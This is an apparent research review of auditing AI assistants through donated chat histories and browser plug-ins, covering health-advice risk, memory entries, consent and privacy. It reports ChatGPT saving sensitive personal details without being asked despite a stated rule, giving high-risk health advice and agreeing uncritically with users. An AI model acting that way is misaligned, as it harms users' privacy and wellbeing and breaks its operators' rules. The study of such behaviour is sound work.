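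Donated records allow a closer comparison because they include dates and model names. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the safety of answers in 15,555 health conversations from donors in four countries. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. In Nigeria, it rose from 4.6 to 30.4 percent. To rule out the possibility that riskier users had moved to the newer models, the researchers looked at 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. In this group, 19.0 percent of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8 percent of those with GPT-5.1.

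This removes differences between people, but someone may ask more serious health questions in December than in September. The paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of timing. Conversation length is a problem here too, since each conversation gets the score of its worst answer. The high-risk share was lower again with GPT-5.2 in all four countries, though in some the figure comes from only a few dozen conversations.

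### Memory entries in real accounts

An export also shows when ChatGPT saved something to its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these saved memories in 80 of the InVivoGPT accounts. To save a memory, ChatGPT calls an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a standard confirmation in the record. The researchers searched for these confirmations and traced each one back to the saved text and the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 saved memories in 65 of the 80 accounts.

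Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed an explicit request, which the researchers detected from words such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT made the other 96 percent without being asked. The paper lists only English trigger words, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed most of them, ChatGPT would still have made the great majority of entries without being asked.

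GPT-4o labeled 28 percent of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 percent (about 144 of 2,050) as containing data from its specially protected categories, such as health or religion. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. Even if all 84 detected requests concerned such data, about 60 sensitive entries would have no detected request. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o's labels for these categories matched the human annotators' only 74 percent of the time. Still, a few clear entries in real accounts are enough to show, without a comparison group, that a company's rule against storing something doesn't always hold.

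Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. They measured this by the overlap between an entry's words and the user's history, but a long history will contain most common words anyway. They also used GPT-4o to check whether each entry followed from the history, which is more informative. This check classified 77 percent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries in the last group may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o was not given.

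*FORGETMENOT* uses invented personas to test what ChatGPT stores, but the people behind these accounts were not trying to test it. However, this method finds only the entries that the tool logged, not memory hidden from users. It also can't show which entries ChatGPT used in later answers.

### Public collections and company studies

Researchers could already study real conversations without recruiting donors. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension, so it mostly contains single chats that somebody thought worth showing. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users knew that their conversations would be recorded and shared. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models through the API, so WildChat lacks whatever the ChatGPT website adds.

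WildChat is far larger than InVivoGPT, with 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but about 95 percent of those users had only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues found just 837 who would have met their own entry rules. They compared a random 300 of these with their donors:

| | WildChat, 300 frequent users | InVivoGPT, 300 donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
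| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days from first to last use | 333 | 714 |

They argue that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. That may partly explain the shorter conversations, but people may also use a free substitute for different things than their main assistant. The donors wrote most of their messages before they had heard of the study, which makes the messages better evidence of what people ordinarily ask.

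The companies themselves can study many more people. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used language models to sort one million Claude conversations into topics without anyone reading them. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covered more than three million conversations in a similar way. It also included a trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. Because the researchers assigned the configurations at random, the trial could show cause and effect, which past chats alone cannot.

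However, outsiders can't check the company reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the companies publish only summaries, in categories they chose themselves. They applied OpenAI's categories to their donated chats and found that "Practical Guidance" covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. When they used software to group the same conversations by similarity, they found separate uses, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. They could examine what a category contains and try another one, but with only 1,252 paid crowdworkers, they couldn't test whether OpenAI's totals for hundreds of millions of users are right.

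Donors can also link records held by different companies. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 people in India donated their Google and YouTube histories along with their ChatGPT chats.

### How common is a behaviour?

Donated chat histories are particularly useful for studying behaviour that people forget or prefer not to admit. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines how often Prolific workers use AI to complete studies. When asked directly, 11 percent of a general sample said they had done so at least once. The researchers then matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers with the times of those workers' Prolific submissions, and found that 68 percent had done so.

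Differences in how often the two groups used ChatGPT can't account for the gap. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 63 percent of the survey sample. But even if every respondent who admitted the behavior was a weekly user, they would make up only 18 percent of the survey's weekly users.

Labelling errors might explain more of it. The 408 donors had made 712,930 submissions, or about 1,750 each. If the classifier wrongly flagged one submission in a thousand, it would wrongly flag at least one submission from 83 percent of workers with that many. Such errors have much less effect on the share of submissions with AI help, which was 1 percent. Donated records therefore usually give a more reliable estimate of a rate per conversation or per submission than of the share of people who have ever done something.

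Donated histories also supply test questions that researchers would be unlikely to invent. One donor in the health study asked for help with muscle toning, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises. The donor had earlier mentioned surgery on the small intestine, and without that fact the advice looks harmless. When the researchers gave Gemini a profile compiled from each user's earlier conversations, it changed its rating to high-risk for about one in four of the conversations it had rated low-risk.

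That figure probably overestimates the hidden danger. Under the new prompt, Gemini had to look for vulnerabilities and could lower a vulnerable user's score by a point. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that Gemini also changed its ratings of likelihood, severity and safeguards, whose scoring rules hadn't changed. But it gave those ratings after analysing the profile, so the instruction to look for vulnerabilities could have influenced them too. Attaching another person's profile to the same conversation, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did in their study of sycophancy, would have shown how much any profile lowers the score. The export also doesn't show whether ChatGPT's software gave the model the earlier details when it answered.

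### Why donation alone can't show unequal treatment

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the histories of 195 donors who had at least moderate symptoms of depression with those of 571 who did not. ChatGPT agreed uncritically with the first group somewhat more often, scoring 1.58 against 1.42 on a five-point scale. This difference does not by itself show that ChatGPT flatters people because they are depressed.

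But the depressed donors also asked for support more often, in 11 percent of the conversations checked for such requests, compared with 5 percent for the other donors. They also wrote more about loneliness and conflicts with other people. When the researchers adjusted for topic, model, date and the users' characteristics, the difference in agreement fell from 0.16 to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that ChatGPT is generally not more sycophantic toward depressed users.

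The data don't quite establish that either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.19, which includes the original 0.16. Adjusting for topic can also remove some of the effect. If an agreeable ChatGPT leads lonely people to bring it more of their problems, then the topic is partly a result of that agreeableness.

The health study found a similar case in Nigeria, where 27.7 percent of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0 percent of men's. Nigerian women also asked about a child or another dependent in 11 percent of their health conversations, compared with 1 percent for men. The gap in high-risk conversations could arise either because ChatGPT gives women worse advice or because women ask questions that are harder to answer safely.

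More donors would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't solve this problem, because donors who differ in the information ChatGPT has about them nearly always ask different questions too. Even if two donors sent the same words on the same day, each would have only one answer, and the difference between the answers could be chance. To find out whether Nigerian women get worse advice, someone would have to send each donated question, word for word, from several women's and several men's accounts.

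## What does a browser plug-in add to an export?

An export leaves out much of what was on the donor's screen, and researchers can't use it to ask the assistant new questions. A browser plug-in runs on the donor's computer while the donor is logged in. It can record the assistant's page as the donor sees it and track where the donor goes next. With the donor's consent, it can also change the page or send a question that the researchers wrote.

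### Three ways to record a conversation

The most direct technique is for the plug-in to save the displayed page's HTML, the code the browser uses to draw the page. Another program later extracts the parts the researchers want. A saved page contains whatever the user could have seen, including links, warnings and advertisements, so researchers can return to it for details they didn't originally plan to study. But the extraction program relies on the answer being in a particular place in the code, so it fails when the company redesigns the page.

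A plug-in can instead copy the data that the page exchanges with the company's server. These data can reveal things the page doesn't display. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied web requests from a commercial panel of American households. They used certain ChatGPT requests to tell conversations apart and to see whether a user was signed in. But a server may send text that never reaches the screen, so a copy of the data doesn't prove what the user saw.

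The third technique is to fetch past conversations from the account. The study of Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions* obtained 464,687 messages from 237 people, who were paid $4 for a survey and another $20 for their chats. Fetched chats resemble an export. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduces a plug-in for sharing chats with researchers that lets users rate the answers and delete conversations before anything leaves their computer.

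| Record | Text of the chat | Links, ads and warnings on the page | The user's next step | Chats from before the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Yes | Only what the company stored | Only within the chat | Yes |
| Saved pages | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the plug-in also tracks tabs | No |
| Copied server data | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the plug-in also tracks tabs | No |
| Fetched history | Yes | Only what the company stored | Only within the chat | Yes |

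One clear disadvantage of continuous recording, compared with an export, is that people with a plug-in know they are being recorded and may ask different questions.

### What a recording catches at the time

Advertising is a good reason to record the page itself. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Google had already extended ads to its AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with many search results. If two people ask ChatGPT about running shoes and see different ads, a file containing only their conversations won't show the difference.

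Reconstructing a page afterwards is a poor substitute for recording it when the user sees it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google result pages. The researchers collected the result pages on April 10 and 11, between ten days and six weeks after the panellists had seen them. About 18 percent contained an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Some pages had probably gained or lost their Overview before they were collected, which would have put visits in the wrong group. If these errors were random, they would have made the difference in click rates look smaller than it was.

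Browsing records show what users did next, which an export can't. Shi and colleagues found that people followed a link to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many questions and ChatGPT answers some of them without searching the web. The panel data also contained no prompts. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also lacked prompts, so it inferred what people were using ChatGPT for from the websites they visited in the minutes before and after. A plug-in can record both the question and the next website.

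### What people were shown and what they chose

The best precedent for combining these records comes from Google Search. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a plug-in around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. The plug-in saved every Google result page that appeared on their screens. The researchers also recorded which results people opened and collected their browsing histories. *Nature* published the final version in 2023. It covers 102,114 result pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge*.

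Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were, using the preprint's figures:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
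| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and the groups then chose news that differed more. A researcher who had only the clicks might have attributed the whole gap of 0.106 or 0.096 to Google.

The results participants saw depended partly on what they typed. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the wording of searches. They used a statistical summary of the words, which can miss differences between similar searches. The study also had no twin accounts for comparison, so it could have missed a little personalisation, but not a large partisan effect across all searches.

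The user's wording matters much more with an assistant. If one person asks for the case against a carbon tax and another asks for the case in favour, each will get what they asked for, and the difference between their answers doesn't show how the assistant treats conservatives and liberals. An auditor therefore has to separate the user's choice of question, the assistant's answer, and what the user does with that answer, because only a difference in answers to the same question could be unequal treatment.

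Even this separation fails in a long conversation, because the user usually responds with another message, which shapes the next answer. If ChatGPT's first answer makes one user anxious and reassures another, they will ask different things next, and the tenth answer will reflect both the product's behaviour and the user's. The first message is the best point at which to compare users, but two donors will rarely type the same one, whether the data comes from a plug-in or an export.

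### Plug-ins for assistants

Several research groups have built recording tools that cover AI assistants. The largest public project is the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University, whose plug-in saves copies of selected web pages and logs browsing. The plug-in's page in Google's extension store listed 6,000 users in March 2025. Researchers and journalists can apply to analyse the data in a secure environment.

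The version notes on that page show how much maintenance such a plug-in needs. The developers added support for ChatGPT in version 1.1.7 and had to fix it in 1.1.13. They added support for Gemini in 1.1.8 and had to fix it in 1.1.14. Google Search poses the same difficulty. In 2018, Robertson and colleagues used Google's activity log to see which results people opened, but by 2020 Google had changed the log and they had to develop another method.

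A plug-in can stop recording without researchers noticing. If a change to ChatGPT's page breaks it on Tuesday and the repair arrives on Friday, donors will seem to have stopped using ChatGPT for three days. The problem is worse if the company gives the new design to only some users at first, because the missing data will then differ between groups of donors. Researchers can detect these gaps by comparing the recordings with an export of the same account, or by having a test account send a known message every day.

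A study by the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University pays participants $10 to keep a plug-in installed for ten days. The plug-in records their browsing and copies pages from Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. These records would show what a person searched for before turning to ChatGPT and whether they checked the answer afterwards. The plug-in may also alter Google Search, and the consent page says participants will learn the study's full purpose only at the end.

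The *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, a Chrome extension from a developer with a Stanford University address, collects chat histories from chatbot platforms. Its November 2025 Chrome Web Store listing doesn't name a study.

*SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a recorder for laboratory sessions that logs clicks, scrolling, typing and result pages on Google and Bing, including AI Overviews and conversations in Google's AI Mode. Researchers can do a dry run to check for layout changes before a participant arrives. The recorder's tests used staged tasks and no real participants, and support for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude is still only planned. For privacy, the paper advises against using personal accounts in such studies. This is sensible for studying search behaviour, but an audit of personalisation needs the history stored in those accounts.

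None of these four projects seems to have published findings about what ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude tells different users. The closest published result from 2026 concerns AI Overviews and comes from a plug-in that changes pages as well as recording them.

### Experiments inside real accounts

A plug-in lets researchers randomly assign conditions in accounts with years of real history. The experiment tests different things depending on whether the plug-in changes what the platform receives or what the user sees.

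Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has used its RegretsReporter plug-in both to collect complaints and to run an experiment. The first version let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to the Daily Dot, 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 volunteers submitted 3,362 reports. About 71 percent of the reports were for videos that YouTube had recommended. Because volunteers chose what to report, the reports show that YouTube recommends such videos but not how often.

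The next version tested whether YouTube's own controls work, using data from 22,722 volunteers, according to Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* The plug-in added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that the researchers randomly divided the people who agreed to the experiment into five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its existing signals:

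- "dislike"
- "not interested"
- "don't recommend channel"
- "remove from watch history"

In the control group, the button sent nothing. Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a rejected video with a later YouTube recommendation, and marked the pairs that were too similar. Even the most effective signal prevented fewer than half of these unwanted recommendations. After "don't recommend channel", about 0.1 percent of recommendations came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group.

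The experiment needed a control group because people who reject a video may also change what they watch. All participants could press the same button, so the groups differed only in what YouTube received. Researchers could test an assistant's thumbs-down button in the same way.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser plug-in to change what users saw on X. The plug-in intercepted the feed before it appeared and sent it to a server, where a language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the plug-in moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds. The feed took about three seconds longer to load for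 everyone, so the delay didn't reveal who was in which group.

In the preprint, 1,256 people completed the study. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), so the effects may be very small. The experiment measures how a feed affects people, not how X chooses posts or whether it treats users differently.

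*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) applied the same approach to an AI product in early 2026, with 1,065 people taking part for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the plug-in removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Because it recorded each page as it loaded, the researchers knew when an Overview would have appeared, which happened in about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the plug-in hid the Overview and 0.38 when they saw it, a reduction of 38 percent. Clicks in other searches didn't differ between the groups, which supports the conclusion that the Overviews caused the reduction. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8 percent.

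Agarwal and Sen also redirected a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational assistant built on Gemini, and recorded everything these participants typed there. Many dropped out, and some installed other plug-ins to get around the redirection. The people who stayed were no longer a random sample, so Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory. People evidently accept a plug-in that hides part of a page much more readily than one that replaces the product they chose.

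### A proposal: the same question with memory on and off

A plug-in could also send the researchers' question to a donor's own assistant, first with memory on and then with it off, so that each donor serves as their own control. No published study seems to have done this. Wang and colleagues used software to send questions through assistants' chat pages, but they deleted stored conversations before each run. A test of memory has to keep those conversations because it measures their effect.

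The design would show whether what an assistant has stored about donors affects its answers, which they can't tell by looking at their chats. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT makes most of its memory entries without being asked, so many people probably don't know what their assistant has stored about them.

Researchers should randomize whether each donor's assistant is tested first with memory on or with memory off. Otherwise, a product update halfway through could look like an effect of memory. The assistant's memory may also store the first test and affect its answers in the second. Researchers could therefore draw two different sets of questions at random for each donor and use one with memory on and the other with memory off. No donor's assistant would then get the same question twice, and differences between the sets would average out across donors.

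Testing each donor's assistant with memory on and off takes far fewer accounts than comparing two groups, because an account's general tendency to get refusals cancels out. In the earlier example of a rise in refusals from 10 to 15 percent, with 20 questions per account and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the auditor needed 164 accounts in each group. With 20 questions per donor in each memory setting, roughly 30 donors are enough if memory has the same effect on everyone, and about 60 if the effect varies between donors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

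But averages can hide personalisation. Suppose an assistant recommends Tesla 35 percent of the time with memory off. With memory on, it does so 65 percent of the time for half the donors and 5 percent for the rest. The average is 35 percent in both conditions, even though memory has changed how often each donor gets the recommendation. To detect this, the plug-in has to send each donor's assistant the same question at least twice in each condition. On average, two answers from different conditions would differ on whether to recommend Tesla 45.5 percent of the time, and two from the same condition 36.5 percent. The 9-point difference is the effect of memory. But repeating questions brings back the risk that earlier tests end up in the assistant's memory, so researchers would have to delete each test chat before starting the next.

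Deletion may not protect the donor either. A test question about depression could leave a false trace in the donor's account, and Jarin and colleagues found that such traces can outlast deletion. Researchers would do better to start with questions that reveal nothing sensitive, such as requests for film or restaurant recommendations, even though the answers to sensitive questions matter more.

The comparison also measures only the effect of what the memory switch controls. An assistant could still respond to background signals, such as location, whether memory is on or off. Comparing answers within each account can't by itself show whether women get worse advice than men. But if the gap between women's and men's answers were larger with memory on than off, memory would be contributing to it.

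### What a plug-in can't see

A browser plug-in records nothing from an assistant's phone app or desktop program, including spoken conversations. No current public figures seem to show how people divide their use of assistants between phones, desktop programs and browsers, so the share that a plug-in misses is unknown. The desktop panel that Shi and colleagues used would count a household that used ChatGPT only on a phone as not using it. In that panel, the share of active households visiting ChatGPT rose from 4.6 percent in October 2024 to a peak of about 7.9 percent by July 2025, while the share visiting Google stayed near 49 percent.

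Researchers usually choose people whose habits already suit the plug-in, or ask participants to change their habits. Agarwal and Sen accepted only people whose main browser was Chrome on a desktop computer. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only on the web. *GPTFootprint*, whose plug-in added a panel to ChatGPT's page, told participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for seven days. Such instructions may affect what people ask, since someone who normally asks about a rash on a phone in bed may not ask about it at a desk.

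Desktop recordings may not show what people see on their phones. Chapekis and colleagues note that an AI Overview on a desktop computer highlighted up to three sources, while on a phone it might show none until the user asked for more. An auditor who relied on desktop recordings would be wrong about which sources many phone users saw.

If an assistant keeps one history for all of a user's devices, as ChatGPT does, a plug-in that fetches the history can also collect the text of chats that began on a phone, though not the ads or links that the phone displayed. A plug-in may also miss private browsing. RegretsReporter collected nothing from private windows, according to Mozilla's *privacy notice*, whereas Agarwal and Sen required participants to let the study's plug-in run there. People may save their most sensitive questions for private windows, although an assistant has no account memory to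 use if they don't log in.

Work accounts are harder to study with any of these methods. Employers often control which plug-ins their staff can install, and a recording could include confidential material about clients or colleagues. ChatGPT's business accounts have no export option in their settings, so an auditor would normally need the employer's cooperation to see how an assistant answers people at work.

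## Who donates, and whose consent is missing?

Researchers get exports and plug-in recordings only from users who agree to donate them. These users may differ from those who refuse, and their chats describe many other people who have not been asked for their consent.

### The people who refuse

Researchers rarely know much about people who refuse to donate their chats. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, earlier titled *The Rise of AI Companions*), however, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users first. Of the 1,131 users who completed the survey, 237 (21 percent) donated chats, although donating paid five times as much as the survey.

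With other measured traits held constant, the odds of donating were about 1.5 times as high for single people as for people in relationships. Long-standing users and people who told chatbots more about themselves were also more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely. Intensive users were also less likely to donate in the regression, although Zhang and colleagues write the opposite in their text.

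To correct for such differences, they used a Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman. It has two equations. The first predicts who donates. Person $i$ does so if $z_i\gamma+u_i>0$, where $z_i$ contains traits measured for everyone, $\gamma$ their weights, and $u_i$ every unmeasured reason. The second describes the outcome, here well-being, as $y_i=x_i\beta+e_i$. If some unmeasured reasons affect both donation and well-being, $u_i$ and $e_i$ are correlated, and the expected outcome for a donor is

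$$x_i\beta+r\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z_i\gamma)}{\Phi(z_i\gamma)},$$

where $r$ is that correlation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $e_i$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The fraction is largest for people whose measured traits made donation unlikely, because they must have had strong unmeasured reasons to donate. Adding this term to the regression keeps those reasons from distorting $\beta$.

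The correction assumes that $u_i$ and $e_i$ follow a joint normal distribution. It also works much better if some variable affects donation but not the outcome, and Zhang and colleagues had none. They predicted donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which are in their model of well-being. Only the added term's curvature then distinguishes it from those variables, which makes the estimates very imprecise. Their confidence interval for the effect of being single is almost five times as wide as in the full survey, though the smaller sample alone would only about double the width.

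Researchers could create the missing variable by offering more money to a randomly chosen half of the people they invite. The extra payment would change who donates, but it couldn't change chats that people had already written.

Without such a model, donated chats say surprisingly little about everyone who was invited. Suppose 25 percent of 1,000 invited people donate, and 8 percent of the donors show some behaviour. That makes 20 people. If none of the 750 others behave this way, the rate among all 1,000 is 2 percent, and if all of them do, it is 77 percent. In general, if a share $d$ donates and a share $p$ of the donors show the behaviour, the overall rate $P$ satisfies

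$$dp\;\le\;P\;\le\;dp+(1-d).$$

The width of this range is $1-d$, the share who refused. Inviting ten times as many people doesn't narrow it if the same share refuses, but an assumption about the refusers can. For example, if the rate among refusers is between half and twice the rate among donors, the overall rate must lie between 5 and 14 percent. The assumption may be wrong, but stating it lets readers judge it.

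In the Character.AI study, 92.9 percent of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Among all 1,131 people surveyed, the rate could be anywhere from 19.5 to 98.5 percent. Even the figure for donors is uncertain, because they chose which conversations to share.

The people whom researchers invite are already a select group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their four-country panel through a website for paid online tasks. About three quarters of the Indian and Pakistani donors were men, and the median donor was 25 in India and 24 in Pakistan. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 1,057 people from this panel, only one of whom was 65 or older. They also point out that donors needed the technical skill to export their data. Researchers can give underrepresented groups more weight, but one person can't represent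 everyone aged 65 or older. Entry rules narrow the sample further. InVivoGPT, for example, required donors to have at least 100 conversations.

### People in someone else's chats

Donors can consent to the use of their own data, but not on behalf of a sister whose divorce they discussed or a patient whose notes they pasted. Donated conversations often include information about other people. For example, Nigerian women in the four-country panel asked health questions about their children and other dependents.

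Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in about 21 percent of the panel's conversations. They told the language model that labelled the conversations to assume a symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. Their figure therefore includes an unknown number of conversations about other people's health.

In the United States, federal research rules count a living person as a research subject if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them. The sister can therefore be a subject without knowing the study exists. An ethics board can waive the requirement for her consent if the study poses only minimal risk, the researchers couldn't practicably do it otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm her rights or welfare.

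In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about matters such as health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but it covers only the person who gives it. For everyone else mentioned in the chats, researchers will usually need the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as collecting no more than the study needs. The GDPR also generally requires researchers to inform people whose data came from somebody else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

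Asking the sister for consent would reveal to her that the donor had discussed her divorce with ChatGPT. So people mentioned in the chats depend mostly on safeguards they have no say in choosing.

Donors' own consent has a weakness too, because few people can foresee what someone could infer from years of their chats. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) presents a tool that shows users inferences drawn from their exported chat history. Showing donors these inferences before they agree would make their consent better informed, but it might put off the people with the most to hide.

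In one study, not even the users had agreed to take part. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) collected 102,627 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had chosen to share through public links. The protests when search engines listed shared chats suggest that many users hadn't expected this. The researchers treated the chats as confidential, analysed them on their own machines and promised to delete them after publication.

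### Safeguards and their price

Each of the main safeguards also removes something that an audit may need:

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What an audit can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Donors remove passages on their own device | Researchers holding text that the donor wanted to keep private | The most sensitive conversations, which may be the ones under study |
| Software replaces names, places and numbers | Readers identifying someone directly | Clues to gender, origin or location that the assistant may have reacted to |
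| A closed server, with models that run locally | Copies reaching other companies or the public | Easy checking by outsiders, and the use of the strongest commercial models |
| A fixed deletion date | Later leaks and new uses | The chance to re-examine the results |

Consistent placeholders can reduce the drawback in the second row. Mollaeefar and colleagues replaced each email address with its own consistent code, so a reader could still tell when two messages mentioned the same address.

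However, automatic filters miss a lot of private data. Mollaeefar and colleagues used fixed patterns and a language model to look for it, and flagged 8 percent of conversations. Three experts then reviewed 200 conversations and found, by majority vote, that 100 contained private data. The software had missed 31 of these, which was about a quarter of the conversations in the sample that it had passed as clean. If the same rate held for the whole collection, around 30 percent of conversations would contain private data, but the sample may not have been representative in this respect.

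The software most often missed details about people themselves, such as jobs and employers. By design, it also had no separate categories for religion, ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation, because people usually reveal these only indirectly. All four are among the data the GDPR protects most strictly.

#### What a history reveals without names

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* tests what remains after filtering, using the same 1,057 donors. Zaman and Garimella had the open model Llama 3.3 remove messages in which users described themselves, for instance as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. The same model then read the remaining messages and guessed each donor's country, gender and age bracket. The percentages of correct guesses follow from the results reported for each group:

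| Trait | Correct guesses | Correct if the model had always given the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81 | 43 |
| Gender | 76 | 66 |
| Age bracket | 52 | 40 |

For most donors whose country or gender the model identified correctly, 5 to 10 percent of their history was enough. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked about technology, and put all 59 people aged 45 or older in the wrong age bracket.

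The result for country is the most impressive but also the hardest to interpret. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed names and places before the test, but in their methods section they describe using it only to count disclosures. Any place names left in the text would have made the country much easier to identify. Writing in Portuguese also points to Brazil, even if the software removed every name and place.

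The experiment shows that filtered chats still reveal sensitive traits, but not how many donors a stranger could name. Knowing that someone is a Nigerian man, for example, only narrows the search to about a hundred million people. Measuring how many donors could be named would require trying to match the chats with other records. Newer models can probably infer more than Llama 3.3, so text that seems safe today may stop being safe while researchers still have it.

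Saved memories pose a related problem because they condense scattered remarks into a short profile. One entry that Zaman and Hoque print, with details altered, describes a 52-year-old farmer who attends a local programme for severe depression. Such a description could be enough to identify someone in a small town.

Their figures don't show that such entries are riskier on average, though. They rated 3.6 percent of the memory entries as high or extreme risk, the same share as for conversations. They also report health information in 41 percent of the 7,051 entries, which contradicts their rating of 82 percent as containing none. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from 1,805 entries that the model classified as health-related because they gave an age, gender or occupation. Without these, about 16 percent of the entries contain health information.

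#### When a filter removes the evidence

In the full four-country collection, Llama 3.3 flagged 34.5 percent of users' messages as containing personal information. Removing all of those messages would leave gaps throughout the histories, and the guessing experiment shows that it wouldn't make the rest anonymous.

Auditors can detect some failures only if they see personal details. A filter that removed medical facts would have hidden the danger in ChatGPT's exercise advice to the donor who had mentioned intestinal surgery. Removing names could likewise hide discrimination, because a name may be what changed the answer.

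Replacing personal details with similar ones preserves more context than deleting them. For the examples they printed, Zaman and Hoque had a language model replace real ages, cities and hospitals with invented ones and keep the medical context. But the invented details may not match the assistant's answer, for instance if it recommended a clinic in the donor's real city.

Researchers could measure how a filter affects their results by asking a small group of donors to let them analyse both the filtered and the original chats on a secure server. If ChatGPT seems to give unsafe advice in 10 percent of the original conversations but only 6 percent of the filtered ones, filtering has lowered the measured rate by two fifths. Researchers should make this comparison separately for each language. Zaman and Hoque's labelling didn't work for Nigerian languages such as Hausa, so a similar filter may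 give less protection to people who write in them.

The strongest filter is a company's decision to leave something out of the export. According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's export no longer seemed to include memory entries by September 2026. Leaving them out keeps donors from exposing these entries by accident, but it also prevents researchers from repeating the studies that found ChatGPT saving sensitive facts without being asked.

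### Plug-ins that copy chats for profit

Commercial plug-ins have copied people's chats without their knowledge, while researchers negotiate access to a few hundred histories. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that eight plug-ins from one publisher, with more than eight million users in total, were copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The largest was Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool advertised as protecting privacy.

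The VPN plug-in worked much like a research plug-in that copies server data. When the user opened an assistant's website, it inserted a script that took over the browser's functions for sending and receiving data. The script copied every prompt and answer, and the plug-in sent them to its publisher's servers even when the VPN was off. Users could stop this only by uninstalling the plug-in.

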